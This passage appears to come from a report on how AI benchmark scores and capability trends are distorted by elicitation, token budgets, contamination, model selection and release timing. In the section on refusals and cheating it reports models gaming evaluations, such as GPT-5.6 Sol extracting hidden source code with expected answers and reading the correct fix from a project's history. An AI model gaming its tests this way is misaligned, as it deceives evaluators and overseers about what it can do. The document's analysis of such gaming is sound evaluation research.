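The same setting can have very different effects on different models. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on 161 general tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 points between low and high reasoning budgets, while GPT-5.4's scores varied by no more than 3.7. GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini therefore shrank from 25.5 points at low to 4.3 at high. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), which measures how well agents can train other models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored higher at medium effort than at high, while its successor, GPT-5.3 Codex, did better at high. *PostTrainBench* suggests that the older model did worse at high effort because it used almost twice as many tokens and had to condense its context more often. Running every model at "high" therefore doesn't bring them all equally close to their best performance.

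### Token budgets and repeated attempts

A tester also has to decide when to stop a model that hasn't finished. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They used the same simple harness throughout, replaced long histories with summaries, and let models submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right.

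| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated submissions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
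| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The last two columns overlap and can't be added together, because models made their repeated submissions within the same runs. Gains on the two programming benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, are small partly because their usual budgets are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks when the budget rises from one million tokens to ten million. But on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, models stopped improving within the small usual budget, and AISI thinks extra tokens help little when a model can't check its own work.

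A small token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. No model it tested could finish a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget raises the success rate on its cybersecurity tasks by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

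Repeated attempts raise a score even if the model gets no better at any task. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a task 30% of the time and the tester counts a success in any of five independent attempts, the expected score is 83%. If the tester averages the five attempts, the expected score stays at 30%. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submission was right, and their models gained most when they were told which answers were wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone who doesn't already know the answer can't always pick the right submission out of several. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission,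 success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

### Refusals and cheating

A score depends partly on how testers count runs that are neither clear successes nor clear failures. For example, a model may refuse a question that its safeguards treat as dangerous. Sun and colleagues counted refusals on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, as wrong answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, they followed the benchmark's rules and failed any run that cost more than $5, even if its solution worked. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 200 questions and answers 171 of the other 190 correctly. It scores 85.5% if refusals count as errors and 90% if the tester leaves them out. The 85.5% figure describes what a user of the released model would get. The 90% figure is closer to what the model knows, but it may be too high if the refused questions were harder than average.

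Cheating can change a result much more. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had run in ReAct. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating runs as failures, which gives a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

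The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings. If the frontier time horizon doubles every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress. None of the three treatments is clearly right, and METR considers none of the resulting figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

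METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but an estimate that uses the trend isn't independent evidence that the trend has continued.

Another approach is to remove the opportunity to cheat and run the test again. The original SWE-Bench Pro can leave the correct fix in the software project's history. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high. They deleted the history and restricted internet access. Raising the effort from low to extra high had increased the score from 61.4% to 77.3% in the original version, but in the corrected version the score was 59.1% at both settings. The sample has only 44 tasks, so a small benefit from effort could still exist,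 but much of the apparent gain probably came from looking up answers. METR adds that prompts and the wording of task instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

### When elicitation changes the slope

To see what all this does to a trend, let *u* be the number of doublings by which a test understates a model's time horizon. The measured trend is then

$$\log_2 h_{\text{measured}}(t) = a + b\,t - u(t)$$

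If *u* is the same for every model, the measured slope is still *b*, as with any error that all models share. If *u* shrinks by *c* doublings a year because testers get better at elicitation, the measured slope is *b* + *c*, and the models' progress looks faster than it was. If *u* grows, their progress looks slower than it was.

The next table uses invented numbers. The frontier horizon doubles every quarter, and the usual harness captures half of it. In October the developer supplies a better harness, which captures all of it.

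| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon with the better harness | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h |
| Usual harness for every model | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h |
| Better harness for October's model only | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 8 h |

In the bottom row, the horizon quadruples between July and October, so the doubling time seems to have fallen from three months to a month and a half. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all four results gives a doubling time of 2.3 months. But the pace at which models improve hasn't changed. The analyst could find the mistake by testing July's model with the better harness, which would give four hours instead of two and restore the three-month doubling time.

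When OpenAI released Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the news site made the same comparison in its launch coverage. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. That is still a very large advance over Sol, but about 37 of the 92 points in the original comparison came from the difference in test conditions.

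The number of tokens testers allow a model can also grow over the years. On FrontierMath, a common limit of one million tokens is ten times what an earlier harness allowed. A chart that combines scores from both periods mixes the effect of better models with the effect of a higher token limit.

Giving every model the same budget avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee the right slope, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI estimated 80% time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks for a range of budgets. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the horizon for frontier models from roughly two hours to 14. Older models gained less, so the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the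 doubling times as 67 to 91 days at the lower limit and 40 to 50 at the higher one.

The first slope describes progress in what models can do with 2.5 million tokens, and the second describes progress with 20 times as many, so neither is simply the true one. The second may be less reliable, because AISI had earlier kept the lower limit after finding that models without it succeeded too often for time horizons to be calculated. The evidence that the slope depends on the token budget is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 60%.

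### One harness for all models, or the best one for each

Testers disagree about whether to give every model the same harness or whichever works best for each. ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal harness allows a fair comparison between developers, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with it. A special-purpose harness can contain much of the solution. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This concern applies less to the Provider Adapter, whose memory features are not specific to any game.

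The case for using the best available harness is that people use models with good tools and will keep improving those tools. An organisation assessing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack needs to know what a capable attacker could do with it, rather than how it performs with a deliberately simple set-up. Anthropic also uses each model's best configuration in its own comparisons. The drawback is that the result depends on how much effort the tester or developer put into the harness, and a new flagship model is likely to get more of that effort than a two-year-old one.

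Testing every model with the same harness can still favour some of them. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with the ReAct harness and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If developers increasingly design models to rely on features such as preserved reasoning, a harness without those features will understate newer models' abilities more than older models' and make progress look too slow.

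METR first tries each model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the main test on separate tasks. This adapts the test to the model without tuning it to the scored tasks. METR's trend therefore measures models together with the harnesses chosen for them.

For estimating the pace of progress, testing models consistently matters more than getting the highest score from the newest one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range, and reporting the whole curve instead of one point. ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labeled results from both of its harnesses. Those results can show a trend with each harness if ARC Prize also runs earlier models with the Provider Adapter.

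## How much can training toward a benchmark raise a score?

A developer can also raise a model's score before anyone runs the test. If training raises the score by ten points on a benchmark but only six on new tasks of the same kind, the other four points are overfitting. Four practices can inflate a published score. Test questions can end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. A developer can also train on tasks that resemble the test, test many versions of a model and release the one that scores best, or publish only the results from benchmarks on which its model does well. Measured effects range from undetectable to about 26 points.

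### Test questions in the training data

Most benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text from the web, so a model may have seen the questions and answers. The most direct check is to write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score drops. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). They had writers produce new problems without help from a language model, matching GSM8K's mix of solution lengths. They kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's and called the set GSM1k.

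The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder than those in GSM8K, which was checked in three ways. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two older language models whose training data predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

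The worst models scored about eight points lower on the new problems. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error of the difference between two tests of this size is about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain such a drop. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's text word for word also tended to drop more. The frontier models of the time barely dropped at all. Either their developers filtered the training data better, or the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without signs of overfitting, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

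Another method is to keep some questions private from the start. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning, has a public and a private part. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two parts correlated at 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public part. But GIM was new, so its public questions had little time to spread.

Testers can also use questions written after a model's training ended, since the model can't have trained on them. LiveBench adds new problems every month, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). SWE-bench-Live does the same for programming. This protection doesn't extend to later models. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) used 300 SWE-bench-Live tasks from October 2024 to March 2025, and a model trained in 2026 may have seen all of them.

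A tester can look for memorised text directly by hiding part of a question and asking the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all three guessed the hidden part far less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.

A related approach is to reword known questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that six models lost 7.0 points on average when 100 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, referred to their subject indirectly, but some of that loss may be because the indirect wording made the questions harder. *CleanScore* (2026) adds control questions to measure gaps that earlier exposure can't explain. It found no advantage consistent with exposure in any of five models on either of two benchmarks,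 but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small effect. For Phi-3-mini, a small model, the advantage on GSM8K could be as large as five points.

The newest study, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), found much stronger evidence of contamination. It examined four public base models, which have finished the first, general stage of training but not the later tuning. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a typo from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

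| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the final column probably understates its ability, because the scores there are calculated as if the model couldn't have solved any leaked question on its own. If ERNIE could have solved about two-thirds of them, which is plausible for tests as easy as GSM8K, its average would still match Hy3's original 79.9. The study shows that ERNIE's lead is unreliable, but it doesn't show which of the four models is best.

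### What the SWE-bench audits found

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software bugs. A model's fix passes if it satisfies tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Many tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name.

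Such flaws lower the score of a model that works only from the description and give an advantage to one that remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and the software release that introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best published score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

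OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem to draw out details they could only know from training. For some problems, all three reproduced an original fix or the exact text of a description. This proves that the models had seen some of the benchmark material in training, but it doesn't show how many points each gained from it.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, after which it withdrew that advice. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit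 that rated 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable.

OpenAI's figures imply that the 80.3% score includes passes on broken tasks. Even if the best model solved every sound task, at least 8 points of its score by the first count, or 14 by the second, must come from broken ones. Tests that accept incomplete fixes account for at most 4 of the 8 points, or 9 of the 14. The remaining points, at least 4 or 5 depending on the count, come from tasks with unstated requirements, overly strict tests or misleading descriptions. A model could pass those by guessing well, remembering the fix or finding it during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

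### Training on similar tasks

A developer can also train on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using its questions. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a small model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

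Arena, which runs the site, objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and doesn't represent live voting. This limits what we can conclude about the leaderboard from the experiment. But live prompts also repeat. Of the live prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Small changes to familiar tasks can reveal training that was too narrow. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between original and altered tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are about 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors, before allowing for the extra precision from repeated attempts and matched tasks. But the altered tasks may just be harder, and the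 study didn't run checks like those for GSM1k. Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrank by only 2.5 points, so most of the drop is common to both models.

The same study found signs that Kimi-K3.1-Pro had seen hidden tests. The researchers asked it to list its instructions for tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and for 34 of 66 tasks it included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor did so for six. A capable model can guess some of these rules. For example, Kimi listed the voice ranges that a hidden test checked for a chorale in the style of Bach, but such ranges are fairly conventional. Better guessing is less likely to explain the whole increase.

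The skill a model gains from targeted training is real if it carries over to new tasks. A model that trains on thousands of cybersecurity exercises and then solves unfamiliar ones has become better at cybersecurity. Its benchmark score is misleading only if readers take it as evidence of a broader ability, such as skill at software work in general. Fresh questions of the same kind can't show whether the model has that broader ability, because it will do well on them too. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) also argues that testers need different kinds of tasks. A model can also overfit and still have real skill. Phi-2, one of the models with a clear drop on GSM1k, still solved more than half of the new problems.

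### Choosing the best variant and the best benchmarks

Suppose a developer tests *N* versions of a model that are equally good. Each score has a chance error with standard deviation *σ*, and the developer publishes only the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the published score is too high by

$$\text{expected inflation} = c_N\,\sigma$$

on average, where *c* is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50.

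Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the weeks before the company released Llama 4 in 2025. To see how much selection alone could raise a score, they submitted the same small model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The error margins of about 21 points imply a *σ* of about 11, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high.

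Arena responds, correctly, that the gap between the two entries is within the expected error, but selecting the highest score favors entries whose error happens to be upward. Its stronger reply is that voting continues after release, so new votes gradually remove the inflation. Arena estimates the inflation at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but Arena points out that this figure depends on a spread they chose arbitrarily.

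Real versions also differ in quality, and choosing a better one is ordinary product development. If the true differences have standard deviation *τ*, luck accounts for a share *σ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²) of the winner's expected lead. With *τ* equal to *σ*, half the lead is real and will remain after new votes, though it may be an advantage only with Arena's voters. The blogger Willison notes that when a developer withdraws its other scores, the public loses information about how good its models usually are.

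Choosing which benchmark scores to publish can inflate results in the same way as choosing which model version to publish. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected results from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The reports used 416 benchmarks, but only 61 models had a score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and only 56 had one on Humanity's Last Exam. Developers have honest reasons to drop a benchmark, such as scores near 100%, so missing scores don't prove that they hid bad results. Readers can avoid the problem by using results from an independent tester who runs the same benchmarks on every model.

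### Could a developer game METR's chart?

In December 2025, a critic of METR's chart argued that developers could easily raise their models' time horizons, even without meaning to. Frontier models' horizons had been between one and four hours for most of the year, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. METR had published short descriptions of the tasks' topics, many of which were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. Developers were already training on such tasks for commercial reasons, and a company that wanted a longer horizon could buy or generate more of them.

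The 14 tasks between one and four hours long span two doublings, or about seven tasks per doubling. If a model passes every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, passing seven more tasks would roughly double its horizon, and each extra pass would lengthen it by about 10%. Two extra passes would add about 22%, which is equivalent to about five weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. That is enough to change the order of two similar models.

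Defenders reply that the trend doesn't depend on those 14 tasks, since it covers six years and similar trends appear in other data. A METR researcher added that many curves besides the logistic one give the same exponential growth. These replies support the long-term trend, but they don't show that the latest models' horizons are unaffected by targeted training.

Private tasks provide a more direct test. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* repeated the analysis of the original suite using only METR's private tasks and its very short ones. With the full trend, the forecast date for models doing month-long tasks moved by about half a year, to mid-2030. One of the METR paper's authors replied that the doubling time on these tasks is roughly eight months, not far from the original result. The reanalysis gives no sign of a large distortion up to early 2025, but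 it could easily miss a moderate one, because the private set had only 32 of the paper's 170 tasks, which by itself makes the error bars about 2.3 times as wide. A single later model can depend much more on the public tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40% without them.

### When overfitting is noise and when it is bias

Some models overfit more than others, which adds noise around the trend. For example, ERNIE's base model and DeepSeek's differ greatly in how many test questions they reproduce. If developers' habits vary without any pattern over time, some models will score too high, but the slope of the trend will stay about right.

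The average amount of overfitting is a bias, and adding models doesn't remove it. As with elicitation, it changes the slope only if it grows or shrinks over time, for example because developers target the same benchmarks harder each year. Suppose true horizons double twice a year and overfitting adds another half a doubling each year. The measured doubling time is then 4.8 months instead of six.

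There are reasons to expect this average to rise. Copies of a benchmark accumulate online, so a later model's training data can contain more of it than an earlier model's. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites research that found contamination increasing over time. Evidence of acceleration is weaker outside mathematics and programming, which would also fit with heavier training toward those two fields, although real progress concentrated there would look the same.

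Nobody seems to have measured how fast the average gain from training toward a benchmark is rising in frontier models. Despite its title, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares only one model with its predecessor, and its base-model results come from a single point in time. The frontier models in the GSM1k comparison showed little overfitting in 2024, and GIM found no advantage on public questions in 2026. An analyst could measure the change by writing a new matched set of questions for the same benchmark every year and checking whether the gap in scores grows. Zhang and colleagues planned to keep testing new models on GSM1k, but the best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K in 2024, which leaves little room for a gap.

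## How do release dates and the choice of models shape a trend?

A trend chart usually plots each model's score against its release date. Chance, test conditions and training toward the benchmark all affect the score. Companies choose the release date partly for business and safety reasons, so it shows only roughly when the capability first existed. Analysts also choose which models to plot, which can change the slope of the trend even if every score is accurate.

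### When did a capability first exist?

A chart could place Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at either of two dates. According to Anthropic, an early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, did not require this restriction.

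Neither date is clearly right. Most of the scores Anthropic published come from the final version of the model, which may not have existed in February, and most people could not use the model even in April. On an index that rises 14 points a year, moving a model's release date by 42 days is equivalent to changing its score by 1.6 points.

A company can also release a model in a form that hides part of what it can do. In June, Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It could score lower than Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark, even though the two share an underlying model and a date.

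Some models have no release date. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and examined internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published a slope ratio of 1.7 for its models. METR's estimate, which includes the newer models, is 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible.

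In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the unreleased models matter more than the small change in the ratio suggests. A reader who saw only the public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace, but thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

Analysts who add unreleased models to a trend need to date every model by the same event. If they date the unreleased models by the end of training and all earlier ones by release, the newest models will appear too early relative to the rest, and recent progress will look faster than it was.

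### How much does a two-month delay matter?

Suppose two models differ by 7 index points and their developer finished them six months apart. The pace is 14 points a year. If the developer releases the first model two months late and the second on time, only four months separate the releases, and the apparent pace is 21 points a year. If only the second is late, eight months separate them and the apparent pace is 10.5. In general,

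$$\text{apparent pace} = \frac{C_2 - C_1}{T + d_2 - d_1}$$

where *C* is each model's capability, *T* is the time between the dates on which the developer finished them, and *d* is the delay before each release. Only the difference between the delays matters, so if both models are two months late, the apparent pace is 14 again.

The same delay distorts the apparent pace much less over a longer period. If two models are finished two years apart and their scores differ by 28 points, the apparent pace is 15.3 points a year when only the first is released two months late and 12.9 when only the second is.

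Release delays can still distort a long trend if they steadily grow or shrink. If each year's models wait two months longer than the previous year's, 12 months of development take up 14 months on the chart, and a pace of 14 points a year looks like 12. Longer safety reviews would have this effect, while stronger competition could shorten delays and make progress look too fast. Release dates are public, but developers seldom publish the dates on which they finished their models, so outsiders can't easily correct for either effect.

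### Product tiers

Developers usually sell several tiers of model at once. Anthropic's Sonnet models are less capable than its Opus models, and in April 2026 the company added the Mythos class above both. A larger model tends to score higher than a smaller one of the same generation, but it costs more to run. A chart that mixes tiers therefore combines differences in size with progress over time.

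Several of the Anthropic models that followed Mythos Preview did not match it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, trailed it. Anthropic (2026) concluded in May that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, describes the model as the most capable Sonnet so far but ranks it below the Opus and Mythos classes. Someone who plotted these releases in order might conclude that progress had stopped in April.

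An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A developer's mid-sized and large models both improve by 14 points a year, and the large ones always score five points higher. The developer releases a mid-sized model in January (150 points), its first large one in April (158.5), another mid-sized one in July (157) and a second large one in October (165.5).

| Comparison | Change in points | Months | Apparent pace per year |
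|---|---|---|---|
| January mid-sized to April large | +8.5 | 3 | +34 |
| April large to July mid-sized | −1.5 | 3 | −6 |
| January mid-sized to July mid-sized | +7 | 6 | +14 |
| April large to October large | +7 | 6 | +14 |

A straight line fitted to all four models rises 18 points a year. Leaving out July's model, which set no record, raises the slope to 19.7. Only comparisons within a tier give the correct rate of 14 points a year.

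The five points gained from the new class are real, since the large model can do more than any earlier one. But they are a jump in level that the developer can repeat only by adding a still larger class. Comparisons within a tier can also mislead, because a developer can make its mid-sized models larger without changing their name.

### Why records are too high

Many trend charts show only models that scored higher than every earlier release, which keeps small, cheap models from lowering the trend line. Anthropic does the same with its own version of the ECI. It acknowledges that this leaves few data points but considers its past trend steady enough that a meaningful departure would be visible.

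The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, for the same reason that the score of a developer's best test variant does. Suppose several companies release models with the same expected score, and the actual scores vary around it independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of five models will score about 2.3 points above the expected score, and the best of ten about 3.1 points above it.

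As with test variants, a retest would tend to remove only the part of that lead due to measurement error. Any real difference would remain, but the record would then reflect an exceptional model rather than a typical one.

A constant upward bias would leave the slope of the trend unchanged, but a growing bias would make progress look faster. Adding contenders increases the bias slowly. If the number of equally capable models rose from five to ten over a year, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the bias would grow by about 0.75 points, and a pace of 14 points a year would appear to be 14.75. This probably overstates the effect, since many new contenders are too weak to have a real chance at the record. Growing noise can matter more. If the standard deviation doubled to 4 points over the same year and the number of models stayed at five, the bias would grow by 2.3 points, and the apparent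 pace would be 16.3. Growing noise is a realistic concern for time horizons, because METR's intervals are wider for recent models than for earlier ones.

Each record also affects which later models appear on the chart. If luck puts a model four points above a trend that rises 14 points a year, the trend takes about three and a half months to reach that score. A model released during that time that scores exactly on the trend sets no record. The chart therefore includes the lucky score but omits the ordinary ones that would have offset it. Plotting more records doesn't remove this bias, because each had to beat all the scores before it.

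Which of two models ranks higher can easily depend on chance. On METR's original task suite, xAI's Grok 4 had a time horizon of 109 minutes (95% interval 48 to 235), while OpenAI's o3, the previous record holder, had one of 94 minutes (48 to 165). If Grok 4's horizon had come out 14% shorter, it would not have appeared on a chart of record-setting models.

### Four ways to prepare the same data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared each set of results in four ways to check whether its conclusions depended on the method. The last column of the table gives each method's main weakness.

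| Method | Data points | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Models that scored strictly higher than all earlier releases | Weaker models don't pull the line down | Lucky scores have a better chance of inclusion |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | A model doesn't need a high score to count | Product tiers can still mix with time, and other companies are missing |
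| Daily maximum | The best score so far, repeated for every day | Busy periods get no extra weight | More frequent releases raise the line |
| Daily interpolated | Daily values on straight lines between records | Release frequency no longer raises the line | Lucky records remain, and jumps look gradual |

Frequent releases can look like faster progress. On a chart with one point per release, ten records in a busy quarter count ten times as much as one record in a quiet quarter. If the trend isn't perfectly straight, the fitted line mostly follows the busy periods. The daily maximum avoids this uneven weighting by giving every day one value, but it still depends on how old the best available model is.

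Suppose the underlying trend rises 14 points a year and every release lies exactly on it. With a release every six months, the best available model is three months old on average, so the daily maximum averages 3.5 points below the trend. With monthly releases, the best model is half a month old on average, and the gap is only 0.6 points. If developers move from the first schedule to the second within a year, the daily maximum gains about 17 points that year instead of 14, even though the models improve no faster. Interpolation avoids this because straight lines between the releases follow the underlying trend on either schedule.

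Interpolation can make a sudden jump look gradual. If a model beats the previous record by eight points after four months without a new record, the interpolated chart shows a gain of two points a month. The daily values also look like far more evidence than they are, since a year of them may come from only five records. Epoch AI allowed for this when it checked how stable its results were. For the two methods with one point per release, it dropped one model at a time, but for the two daily methods it dropped a continuous block covering 10% of the data.

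Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with all four methods, including acceleration on three of its four measures of capability. Release frequency is therefore unlikely to explain its results. The agreement is weaker evidence against lucky records, because three of the methods start from record-setting models and only the fourth, which uses named releases, doesn't select models by score.

An analyst also has to decide which companies to include. METR's slope ratio of 1.9 covers only Anthropic's models. With models from all developers it is 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The two ratios also describe different things, since a company that starts behind and catches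 up can improve much faster than the industry's frontier.

### Models that evaluators measure late or not at all

Analysts can plot only the models that someone has tested. METR warns readers not to treat its tracker as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR has too little capacity to test every release. It added GPT-5 in the week of its release, but took 25 days to add Claude Opus 4.5 and 39 to add Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tracker lists Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

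METR plots each result at the model's release date, so a late result doesn't distort the trend once it arrives. Until then, the newest part of the trend is missing a model. If evaluators test impressive models quickly and put off ordinary ones, the latest points will also be too high on average.

Changing a test can also remove older models. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of 33 models, and the number of record-setting models fell from 17 to 11. METR left out some models because they were no longer available, and others because they had been far from the frontier at release. Re-measuring GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the testing software, so METR kept their old values in its long-run trend.

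The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 with the new suite. METR attributes this to the new measurements, which lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. But the two trends also use slightly different sets of models, so the comparison is not exact.

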